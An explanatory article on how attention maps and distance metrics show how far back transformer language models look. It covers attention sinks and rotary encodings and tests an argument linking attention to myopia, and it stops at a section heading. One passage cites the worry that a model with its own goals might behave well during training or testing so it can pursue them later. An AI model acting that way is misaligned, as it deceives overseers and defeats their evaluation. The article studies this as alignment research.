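# Attention patterns as evidence of how far back a language model looks, and what they show about myopia

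## How a transformer reads earlier text, and the argument from attention to myopia

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, and at each step it can draw on the text that came before. Transformers, the design behind most current language models, do this through a component called attention. Attention gives every earlier position in the text a number between 0 and 1, called its attention weight. Researchers can plot these weights as attention maps, which show whether the weight falls on the last few words, on a sentence several pages back, or on both. They read the maps as evidence of how far back a model looks, and sometimes also as evidence of whether it is myopic, which means, roughly, that nothing beyond the next word matters to what it computes.

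### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. To generate new text, a program samples one token from the model's output, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

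Inside the model, each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward network, and each part reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and what one layer adds stays there for later layers to read unless one of them removes it. Each token position has its own stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

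The feed-forward network treats each position separately, so only attention carries information from one position to another. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) say in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that this makes attention patterns "natural to study". Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, which can use only the present token. At best, it learns which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". With one attention layer, the model can also attend from the present token B to an earlier token A and adjust the probability that C comes next.

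### Queries, keys, values and the causal mask

An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers still use for experiments, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Mistral-7B, a larger open model, has 1,024. For every position, a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query of the position that is reading, which works like a search term, with the keys of the positions it may read from, which work like labels. The value holds the content that the head passes on.

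Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the formula that combines these vectors. With the mask written out as a separate term $M$, it reads:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions. The product $QK^{\top}$ contains a score for every pair of positions. Each score is the dot product of a query and a key, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The formula divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Vaswani and colleagues added this step because they suspected that dot products of vectors with many entries grow so large that softmax hardly responds to small changes, which would slow learning. Softmax then turns each row of scores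 into positive weights that sum to 1, and multiplying by $V$ gives the weighted average of the values. The head multiplies this average by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the reading position.

The term $M$ is the causal mask. It is 0 when the position being read is at or before the reading position and minus infinity when it is later, so softmax gives every later position a weight of exactly 0. Without the mask, a model in training could read the token it should predict. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this causally masked design as the standard architecture of the GPT, Gemini and Claude models, with a caveat about how much the companies have made public. The design is documented for GPT-2, GPT-3 and Gemini, and Anthropic's research papers imply it for Claude, but OpenAI has not disclosed the architectures of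 GPT-4 and GPT-5.

How far back a head can read depends first on the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) gives windows of 32,768 tokens for Mistral-7B and 131,072 for Llama-3.1-8B. Within the window, standard attention reaches any earlier position in a single step. In recurrent networks, an older design, information passes from token to token, so the number of steps grows with distance. Vaswani and colleagues argued that attention's shorter paths make long-range dependencies easier to learn.

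To save computation, some designs use local attention, in which a head can read only a window of recent positions. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) points out that a model with only local attention computes its prediction from a fixed-length stretch at the end of the input. Text before that stretch cannot affect the prediction.

Standard attention sets no such limit, but a model may still make poor use of the text it can reach. According to *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), models use their context less well as the input grows longer. The paper also cites earlier work in which models retrieved information from the middle of a long context much less accurately than from its beginning or end. The size of the window therefore does not determine how far back a model looks in practice,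 so researchers examine the attention weights.

### Reading an attention map

Suppose a model reads "The dog chased its", with one token per word. The following table gives invented weights for a single head.

| Reading position | The | dog | chased | its |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| chased | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| its | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

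Each row shows how one reading position divides its attention. The bottom row shows that at "its" the head gives 0.70 of its weight to "dog", two tokens back. Softmax computes these weights from the head's scores. If the scores at "its" are 0, 1.95, 0.41 and −0.69, softmax raises the number e to each of them, which gives about 1, 7, 1.5 and 0.5, and then divides each result by their sum, 10, to produce the row.

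The model then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results. Real values are vectors, often with 64 or 128 entries, but this example uses single numbers: 1 for "The", 10 for "dog", 2 for "chased" and 4 for "its". The result at "its" is 0.10 × 1 + 0.70 × 10 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 4 = 7.6, and 7.0 of that comes from "dog".

Each column corresponds to a token being read and shows how much weight it receives from itself and from each later token. "Dog" receives 0.70 from itself, 0.60 from "chased" and 0.70 from "its". Columns need not sum to 1. This one sums to 2.00, and the column for "its" sums to 0.05. Early tokens tend to have larger sums because more later positions can read them. The causal mask produces the zeros in the upper right. The only nonzero weight in the first row is always 1.00, because the first token can read only itself.

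In an attention map of a long text, weight along the diagonal goes to the current token or its close neighbors, and weight toward the lower left goes to tokens far back. A vertical stripe marks one token that many later positions read. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026), a tutorial, lists diagonals and vertical stripes among the common patterns. It compares weight near the diagonal, which is frequent in early layers, to an n-gram model, an older kind of language model that predicts from only the last few words. Its examples of stripes often fall on the first position, where many heads place much of their weight whatever the text is about. This pattern is called an "attention sink".

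The attention map shows which tokens a head reads from, but not what information it moves from them. That depends on the matrices that produce the values and write the result. Elhage and colleagues stress that selecting the source tokens and determining what to move from them are separable computations.

### Next-token training

Training, rather than an engineer, determines where a head attends. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values start out random, and training adjusts them along with the rest of the model. At every position in a text, the model outputs probabilities for the next token. The training program then computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. If "tail" follows "its", the loss at that position is 0.69 if the model gave "tail" a probability of 0.5, and 3.00 if it gave 0.05.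 The program combines the losses from all positions and changes the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the total. After many repetitions, the heads have whatever attention patterns helped lower the loss.

The causal mask allows a model to train on every position in a text in one pass. In the example, the row for "dog" helps predict "chased" and the row for "its" helps predict "tail", and neither row has access to the word it helps predict.

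### Looking back and looking ahead

A model's backward reach is how far back earlier text can be and still affect a prediction. Its forward horizon is how far ahead its present computation anticipates or serves later tokens or outcomes.

People who work on AI safety have reasons to ask about both. Backward reach matters to a company that places a rule at the start of a long conversation and wants to know whether the rule still affects a reply ten thousand tokens later. It also matters to someone investigating a harmful answer who wants to know which part of the earlier text caused it.

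Interest in how far ahead a model looks comes largely from a worry about deception. A model with goals of its own might behave well during training or testing so that it can pursue those goals later. A model that did not care about the future would have no such motive, so some alignment researchers have discussed myopia as a possible safeguard. They use "myopic" in three senses, for a model that does not think about the future, one that does not value accuracy on later tokens, or one that ignores the effects of its own outputs.

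It is hard to observe directly how far ahead a language model looks, but attention weights are easy to obtain, since a single pass over a text yields the maps of all heads. This can lead people to use the maps to judge how far ahead the model looks as well as how far back.

### The argument in five premises

Researchers have read attention maps for distance since the transformer was introduced. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention could make models easier to interpret, and their appendix includes a map for a sentence containing the phrase "making ... more difficult". At the word "making", several heads attended strongly to the distant words that complete the phrase, which they presented in the caption as attention "following long-distance dependencies". The map came from the part of their translation model that has no causal mask, so those heads could also attend to words to the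 right. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) applied the same approach to GPT-2 small, where heads can only look back.

Getting from such a map to a conclusion about myopia takes several more steps, and an example helps distinguish them. Suppose that in a 3,000-token story, a woman hides a key under a blue pot on the first page. Near the end the text reads "she knelt and lifted the blue", and the model gives "pot" a high probability. At the token "blue", one attention head puts most of its weight on the word "pot" in the opening scene, about 2,900 tokens back. The argument from this pattern goes as follows.

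1. Weight on a distant token shows that the head takes information from it.
2. The position attended to is where that information came from.
3. The information changes the prediction.
4. Using distant text is long-range reasoning.
5. A model that reasons over distant text is not myopic, and one that attends only to recent tokens is.

The attention formula supports the first premise. A head's output is a weighted sum of values, so a token with a large weight has a large share in the sum. Many readers of attention maps would accept Elhage and colleagues' general statement: "The fundamental action of attention heads is moving information." In the story, some information moves from the early "pot" to the late "blue".

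Premise 2 is about where the information that attention moves comes from. An attention map labels each column with a token of the text, so a reader who sees weight in the column "pot" will naturally assume that the head has fetched information about that word in that place. The head reads the residual stream at that position, and according to the premise, the contents of the stream there belong to "pot".

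The third premise is about the model's output rather than a single head. It implies that the model would have given "pot" a different probability without the opening scene. The architecture allows such an effect. Ferrando and colleagues show that the scores for the next token are a sum of contributions from every head, every feed-forward network and the starting vector of the current token. Whatever a head adds to the stream at the last position can therefore affect the prediction both directly and through later layers.

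Premise 4 describes what the model does with the distant text, and researchers differ in how strongly they describe it. Vig and Belinkov found that attention spans the greatest distances in the deepest layers of GPT-2 small, and concluded that these layers capture longer-distance relationships. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) sorts heads by the average distance they look back and takes a large average as a sign of "frequent long-range dependencies". Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, use the same measure on a model that solves math problems, but make a stronger claim. When attention jumps back at the start of a new phrase, they describe the model as consulting longer-range context to draft an introductory token, and they call such tokens "preplan" tokens because they treat looking back as part of planning the next step.

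The fifth premise has two halves. The positive half relies on the intuition that if a detail from 2,900 tokens ago still affects the present word, the model seems to be using the whole story, and a system that uses the whole story does not seem confined to the next word. The negative half relies on the comparison with n-gram models. A head whose weight never leaves the diagonal resembles a system that only continues the last few words, which is what many people mean when they call a language model short-sighted.

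Researchers who study myopia define it by what a model's computation is for. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) defines a myopic model as one whose computation at each position serves only the prediction at that position, without regard for the loss at later ones. In the fifth premise, whether a model is myopic depends instead on where in the earlier text its attention weights fall.

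## Measuring how far back an attention head looks

One pass through Mistral-7B produces 1,024 attention maps, which is too many to compare by eye, so researchers summarize each head with a few numbers. These usually measure how far back the head's attention weight lies on average, how widely the weight spreads, how much the pattern changes from one text to another, and how much weight lies beyond a chosen distance.

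### Distance, entropy, variability and distant share

Vig and Belinkov measure a head's mean attention distance by averaging the distance between tokens over a whole collection of texts, with each pair of tokens weighted by the attention between them:

$$\bar D=\frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{i,j}(x)\,(i-j)}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{i,j}(x)}$$

Here $x$ is a text, $i$ the reading position, $j$ the position being read, and $\alpha_{i,j}$ the attention weight. In the invented map for "The dog chased its", the row for "its" gives an average distance of 0.10 × 3 + 0.70 × 2 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 1.85 tokens. The rows for the three earlier words give 0, 0.30 and 1.00, so the head's mean over the whole text is 3.15 / 4, or about 0.79 tokens. The early rows lower the mean because they have few tokens to look back at.

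Attention entropy measures how widely a row spreads its weight:

$$H_i=-\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{i,j}\log\alpha_{i,j}$$

The entropy of an attention row is 0 when one token gets all the weight and $\log i$ when all $i$ available tokens get equal shares. With natural logarithms, the row for "its" has an entropy of 0.91, against a maximum of 1.39 for four tokens. Entropy does not measure distance, so a head that always reads the previous token and a head that always reads one token 2,000 positions back both have an entropy of 0. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) also warns that low entropy does not establish that the attended positions are relevant.

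Vig and Belinkov's third measure, attention variability, compares a head's maps across texts. For each pair of positions they average the weight over all texts, giving $\bar\alpha_{i,j}$, and then measure how far the individual texts depart from that average:

$$V=\frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}\left|\alpha_{i,j}(x)-\bar\alpha_{i,j}\right|}{2\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{i,j}(x)}$$

A head with the same attention map for every text scores 0. Suppose that at the third position a head puts all its weight on the first token in one text and on the second token in another. The average weight on each of those tokens is 0.5, and the score for that position is also 0.5. With more texts and more tokens to attend to, the score can approach 1. High variability suggests that the words determine where the head attends, and low variability suggests that position does.

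The distant share is the part of a row's weight that lies at least $k$ tokens back, $\sum_{j\le i-k}\alpha_{i,j}$. For the token "its", the distant share is 0.80 with $k=2$. *LongAttn* (2025) averages this share over all of a document's tokens in a model's first layer to select training documents in which distant text matters. *BOSCH* (2026) instead ranks heads by how much of their weight falls inside a window of recent tokens.

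### GPT-2 small on single sentences

Vig and Belinkov's study of GPT-2 small was an early example of this kind of measurement. They computed the measures for every head on 10,000 sentences from English Wikipedia, which was not in the model's training data. The sentences averaged 27.7 tokens. They left out the weight on each sentence's first token, a common attention sink.

Mean distance was greatest in the deepest layers and smallest in layers 2 to 4, counting from 0. It was greater in layers 0 and 1 than in the layers just above them, perhaps because many of their heads spread weight over all the available tokens. The standard deviation across heads was 3.6 tokens, and heads in the same layer could differ widely. The head with the greatest mean distance, 14.2 tokens, was in layer 5 and had one of the lowest entropies, 0.41, because it concentrated on single words in repeated phrases. Over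 all heads, distance and entropy correlated moderately (r = 0.61), so some of the apparent long reach is diffuse attention.

The length of the sentences limits what we can conclude from these numbers. In a sentence of 28 tokens the greatest possible distance is 27, and only the last token can look that far back. A head that spread its attention evenly would average 6.75 over the whole sentence, so 14.2 is high for such short texts, but we can't infer from it what the head would do with 2,000 tokens. The model also saw each sentence without the surrounding text, so no head could look back to an earlier sentence, for example to find what a pronoun refers to. The finding that the deepest layers look farthest back was therefore shown only for distances within a sentence. Vig and Belinkov asked for further work on much longer texts and on other kinds of writing.

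Attention patterns in short texts do not always appear in longer ones. *DAM* (2025) plotted three heads of Llama 3.2 3B on texts of 32, 64, 128 and 256 tokens. One head in layer 11 had a clear band of attention to recent tokens at 64 tokens, but the band was gone by 256. A head in layer 26 kept its vertical stripes as the text grew. Someone who saw only the maps for short texts would classify the layer 11 head as local.

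### What an average distance hides

A head's mean distance can change even when its behavior does not. For example, a head might give equal weight to every token it can attend to. At position 101, the distances run from 0 to 100 and average 50. At position 1,001, they run from 0 to 1,000 and average 500.

Conversely, heads that behave differently can have the same mean. A head that always reads the token 50 positions back has a mean distance of 50. A head that puts 0.95 of its weight on the current token and 0.05 on a token 1,000 positions back has the same mean (0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 50), although it never reads anything near 50 positions back.

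| Head | Mean distance | Median distance | Share 65 or more back | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50 back | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 on current token, 0.05 on one 1,000 back | 50 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Uniform, at position 101 | 50 | 50 | 0.36 | 4.62 |
| Uniform, at position 1,001 | 500 | 500 | 0.94 | 6.91 |

A median keeps a few very distant reads from dominating the result, but in the second row it hides the distant read. Several percentiles are more informative. Oskin reports them for 16 heads of Mistral-7B that read from earlier occurrences of the current word. In 4,531 cases, copying from the place these heads read matched the model's own prediction and a simple text-matching rule did not. The median distance in those cases was 72 tokens, but the 10th percentile was 13 and the 90th was 695.

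Fixed windows separate the first two rows of the table if the cutoff is between 50 and 1,000 tokens. The cutoff is a convention, though. Oskin counts a token 100 positions back as far, while Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention*, count it as local. *ACC* (2026) avoids a single cutoff by dividing the whole range into 32 bands of equal width for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Equal bands are coarse at short distances, where most heads place much of their attention. In a text of 32,000 tokens, each band would be 1,000 tokens wide, so the previous token and a token 900 back would share a band.

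Another remedy is to compare a head with uniform attention at the same position. Dividing its mean distance by $(i-1)/2$, or its entropy by $\log i$, gives 1 for the uniform head in a text of any length. But for the head that always reads 50 tokens back, the corrected distance falls from 1.0 at position 101 to 0.1 at position 1,001. The corrected entropy stays at 1 for the uniform head and 0 for the other, but it doesn't measure distance. Since neither the mean distance nor the corrected distance is constant for both heads, a distance needs to be reported with the position and text length at which it was measured. The same is true of uncorrected entropy, which *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) measures at four stated positions, from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens into the text.

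Averaging over heads loses information, as averaging over distances does. *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) averaged attention over the heads of Qwen2.5-7B and of a Llama 3 model with a million-token context window. Both models gave markedly more weight to the current token and its nearest neighbors. That average could result from every head attending nearby, or from a mix in which a minority of heads attend far back almost all the time. *Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers* (2019) had already found both short-range and long-range heads. Its method learns a separate span for each head during training and penalizes long spans, so a head has a long span only if the extra reach lowers the prediction loss by more than the added penalty.

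Ranking the heads of one model avoids some of these problems, since all of them process the same text. Li and colleagues, for instance, call the 30 percent of heads with the shortest mean distance local and the 30 percent with the longest global. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether such a ranking matters in practice, using diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. Removing the quarter of heads with the greatest mean distance hurt accuracy much more than removing the quarter with the smallest, and the gap widened as the distance between the blank and the evidence for an answer grew. The ranking therefore distinguishes heads that have different functions, but it does not give an absolute distance, because the top quarter would count as global even in a model where no head looked past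 the last hundred tokens.

### Longer texts and current models

Oskin's census of Mistral-7B is among the most detailed measurements on longer text. It covers every head on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Oskin excluded the attention weight on attention sinks and sorted the rest by where it fell.

| Where the weight fell | Share |
|---|---|
| Current token | 7.2% |
| Previous token | 8.1% |
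| 2–8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9–16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17–64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| Content words and other content tokens, 65 or more back | 18.4% |
| Function tokens such as articles and commas, 65 or more back | 17.3% |
| Repeated words, sentence starts, numbers and other special targets | 11.7% |

About half of the attention weight stays within 64 tokens, and between 36 and 47 percent goes farther, depending on where the special targets lie. Halfway through such a passage, uniform attention would put over 90 percent of its weight more than 64 tokens back, so the model does favor recent text. Still, its heads are not simply local, since far content was the largest single category for 490 of them, ahead of the previous token, which was largest for 214. Most heads spread their weight across several categories, and the median head's largest category held only 23 percent.

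In the census, far content received 18 or 19 percent of the weight in every group of layers, without the steady increase with depth that GPT-2 small showed on sentences. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because they come from different models, text lengths and measures. Depth does matter for the narrower task of finding a particular token far back. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) scored the heads of two Qwen3 models on this task and found the high scores in a minority of heads, almost all in the second half of the layers. A claim that deep layers look farther therefore needs to specify whether it is about all the weight or only successful retrieval.

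How far back a head looks can also vary from one token to the next. Donhauser and colleagues call a head local at a given token if at least 60 percent of its weight falls on the most recent 112 tokens or on the first 16, which they include because these act as attention sinks. In Llama 3 8B, some heads were local more than 95 percent of the time, others less than half the time, and a third group switched depending on the token. They then ran the model on long-context tasks with local heads restricted to those nearby and initial tokens. They could restrict up to 60 percent of the heads without hurting performance when they used one fixed list, and up to 90 percent when they chose the heads again at every token. Most heads can therefore do without distant text at most tokens, but which heads need it keeps changing, and averaging over a whole text hides this variation.

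Longer inputs change the weights even when the scores stay in the same range. Suppose one token's score exceeds all the others by 5. Softmax then gives it a weight of 0.60 among 100 tokens but only about 0.015 among 10,000, because each of the other tokens takes a small share. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, softmax attention approaches uniform attention as the text grows. Trained models can counteract this to some extent by separating their scores more sharply. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained on longer sequences had lower entropy at every length it tested.

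Heads in the same model respond differently to input length. *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measures a head's effective length, the number of tokens that receive a meaningful share of its weight. One version of the measure is $1/\sum_j\alpha_{i,j}^2$, which equals 1 if one token gets all the weight and $i$ if attention is uniform. In Llama 3 8B, a head in layer 0 had an effective length of a few hundred tokens that grew roughly in line with the input, while a head in layer 29 stayed at one or two tokens.

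The same amount of attention may retrieve different kinds of information from different distances. In *Dual Dimensionality for Local and Global Attention*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) grouped the tokens read by Pythia-2.8B into distance bands and added up the attention-weighted values in each band. They then counted how many independent directions were needed to account for 90 percent of the variation in these sums. The number generally fell with distance, up to 1,856 tokens. This means that what heads gather from distant text varies in fewer ways than what they gather from nearby text, which attention distance does not measure.

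### How position encodings favor some distances

The dot product of a query and a key contains no information about how far apart the two tokens are, so designers add it. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's starting vector. Most current models use rotary position encodings, which leave the starting vector alone and rotate the queries and keys instead. The entries of each vector form pairs, and each pair is treated as a point in a plane that turns by an angle proportional to the token's position. When a query at position $i$ meets a key at position $j$, the rotations partly cancel and only their difference remains:

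$$\text{score}(i,j)=\sum_{m} |q_m|\,|k_m|\cos\big(\phi_m+g_m(i-j)\big)$$

For pair $m$, $|q_m|$ and $|k_m|$ are the lengths of the query and key parts, $\phi_m$ is the angle between them before rotation, and $g_m$ is the speed of rotation. In the original settings, the fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. If the query and key parts point the same way before rotation, the cosine changes with distance as follows.

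| Distance in tokens | Fastest pair | Slowest pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | −0.95 | 0.54 |

The fastest-rotating pair distinguishes neighboring tokens, but it repeats about every six tokens, so it can't locate distant ones. The slowest-rotating pair barely changes with distance until the query and key are thousands of tokens apart, so it can match their content almost wherever the key is.

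Rotary encodings allow a head to attend more to nearby tokens but do not force it to. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) prove that for random queries and keys, the expected score is 0 at every distance. They also prove that for any query and any chosen distance, some key makes the attention weight largest at exactly that distance. They dispute the common belief that rotary encodings make attention fade with distance. The usual argument for that belief assumes that queries and keys are constant vectors that already point the same way.

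In the open model Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found heads that use the fastest pairs to attend almost entirely to the current token or the previous one. They prove that a head without position encoding cannot learn either pattern. Overall, though, the model relied mostly on the slow pairs, which they suspect carry meaning. Oskin's measurements on Mistral-7B are consistent with this. For keys 1,000 to 8,000 tokens back, the slowest 15 of 64 pairs carried 59 percent of the score, compared with the 23 percent expected from an even division. Keeping only those 15 pairs for every key more than 1,024 tokens back raised the prediction loss by just 0.03, while keeping only the fastest 15 raised it by 6.85. The larger increase ruined the model's predictions, largely because the heads lost their attention sinks. A head that reads from far back therefore finds its target mainly by content and only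 roughly by position.

### Position-driven and content-driven heads

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, define positional and symbolic behavior by what happens to a head's attention scores when tokens swap places. A head acts positionally if the scores stay at the same positions regardless of which keys are there, and symbolically, or by content, if the scores move with the keys. Urrutia and colleagues prove that a head can do both at once only if it gives all earlier tokens the same score, which makes its attention uniform.

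One test of real models used prompts with 256 statements, such as "Alice likes the color red", followed by a question about one person. The experimenters then swapped blocks of the prompt. If a head attends mostly to the second block and that block is swapped with the fifth, a position-driven head will still attend mostly to the second position, while a content-driven head will attend mostly to the fifth, where the text now is. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 models, content-driven behavior was associated with slow rotation and position-driven behavior with moderately fast rotation. This test is more direct than measuring variability, which can also be low because the texts in a collection happen to resemble each other.

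Some heads combine the two. Barbero and colleagues describe one in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text.

Because of this difference, a measured distance may describe either the head or the text. One GPT-2 head in Vig and Belinkov's study attends to the previous token in nearly every sentence, with a variability of 0.004, so a distance of about one token describes the head itself. The head that averaged 14.2 tokens follows repeated phrases, so its average depends on how far apart the repetitions are in the Wikipedia text. Likewise, the head that connects "blue" with "pot" in the story of the hidden key attends 2,900 tokens back because the opening scene is there. Moving that scene to the previous page would shorten the distance to a few hundred tokens without any change in the model.

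## Attention sinks, where weight on a distant token carries little information

According to Premise 1, weight on a distant token shows that the head takes information from it. The most common long-distance pattern in language models is an exception. Vig and Belinkov found that 57 percent of the attention in GPT-2 small went to the first token of the sentence, and some heads gave it more than 97 percent on average. Attention seemed to go there by default when there was nothing relevant elsewhere, so Vig and Belinkov called it "null attention". The current name, attention sink, comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023).

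### Why a head needs somewhere to put its weight

Softmax weights are positive and sum to 1, so a head that has something useful to add at only a few positions must still distribute its full weight at all the others. If it weighted all earlier tokens equally there, it would add an average of unrelated values to the residual stream. It can avoid this by putting most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero.

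One head in Gemma 7B attends to the preceding token if it is an apostrophe and to the start marker otherwise. In the example Barbero and colleagues give in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, the start marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest, so the head changes the residual stream strongly after an apostrophe and hardly at all elsewhere. They call the second case an "approximate no-op", an operation that does almost nothing.

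Xiao and colleagues attribute the first token's role as a sink to the causal mask. Every later position can read the first token, but fewer can read a token in the middle of the text, so training can more easily turn the first token into a sink. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found that the first token's key and value vectors in Llama 3 8B were much shorter than those of other tokens. Its key pointed in nearly the same direction as most queries, which gave it the highest scores even though short keys normally produce low ones.

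In GPT-2 small, the sink depends on the first position, not on the word there. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, ran the model on 300 passages of English, math problems and code, each cut to 40 tokens. In eight of the twelve layers, tokens in the second half of a passage gave the first position an average weight of 0.563. Setting the first word's vector to zero but keeping its position vector left the weight almost unchanged, at 0.561. Keeping the word but giving it the second token's position vector reduced the weight to 0.017.

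They traced the cause to three parts of the model. The feed-forward network in the first layer turns the first position vector into a vector with three extremely large entries. The key matrices of later layers turn those entries into a key that matches a constant vector GPT-2 adds to every query, which raises the first position's score for every query. Many other models lack this constant vector or use no position vectors but still form sinks, so training evidently produces the same pattern through different mechanisms.

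### What happens when the sink is missing

Xiao and colleagues studied sinks because they wanted models to process endless text with limited memory. A program that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and an obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones. They tried this with Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 5 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

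| Tokens kept in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The last 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks in place of the first 4, and the last 1,020 | 5.60 |

The line breaks restored almost all of the model's performance, even though they contain none of the text from the book's opening. The model needed tokens in those positions, but their content mattered little.

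The collapse in the first row follows from the softmax formula. If a token with a weight of 0.6 disappears, the remaining weights, which summed to 0.4, must now sum to 1, so each grows by a factor of 2.5. The head then adds 2.5 times as much of the other values to the stream, and this happens in most heads at once. Deleting the first tokens can ruin a model's predictions even though no information about the text is lost.

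Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also protect the model from mixing its tokens too much. Each attention layer blends information from different positions, and after many layers the vectors at those positions can become so similar that the model can't tell them apart. To test this, they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example from "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the vectors changed throughout the model. The change spread much further when they removed the start marker, and the attention maps they plotted became smoother.

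This result is hard to interpret because some of the extra spread may come from the damage that removing the marker does to the model. When Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with the marker always in first place, removing the marker raised its loss from 2.69 to 7.56, and Gemma 7B may depend on its marker in the same way. Their experiments on context length give clearer support. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on equal amounts of text but with different context lengths. Models trained on stretches of 128 tokens had almost no sinks, while those trained on much longer stretches had many. This fits the argument, since a longer context gives each token more to mix with.

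### How common sinks are

To compare models, Gu and colleagues count the heads that have a sink. Barbero and colleagues call the result the sink rate:

$$\text{sink rate}=\frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\alpha_{i,1}^{(\ell,h)}>\varepsilon\right)$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of heads in each layer and $T$ the number of tokens in the text. For each head, the inner sum averages the weights in the first column of the attention map. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if that average exceeds the threshold $\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise. Gu and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.3.

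In the map for "The dog chased its", the first column averages (1.00 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10) / 4 = 0.40. The head would count as having a sink, although from the second word on it attends mostly to "dog". Short texts inflate the average because the first token can attend only to itself and the next few have few other tokens to attend to. Gu and colleagues found that the sink rate tends to fall as texts get longer, so they measure all models on texts of the same length, usually 64 tokens.

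By this measure, 99 percent of the heads in Llama 3 8B had a sink on ordinary text, compared with 97 percent in Mistral-7B and 77 percent in GPT-2 XL. Most heads still had a sink on strings of random tokens (91, 75 and 70 percent, respectively). But when the input was a single token repeated, the rate fell to 0 percent in the Llama and Mistral models. Every position then has the same vector as the first, so the weight spreads over all of them.

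Barbero and colleagues used a stricter threshold on three sizes of Llama 3.1. The sink rate, here the share of heads that give the start marker more than 0.8 of their weight, was 46 percent with 8 billion parameters, 73 percent with 70 billion and 78 percent with 405 billion. They also write that almost 80 percent of the largest model's attention in a typical prompt falls on the start marker. This is compatible with its sink rate, which implies that the marker receives at least 62 percent of all attention (78 percent of heads times 0.8).

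### Correcting the attention distance

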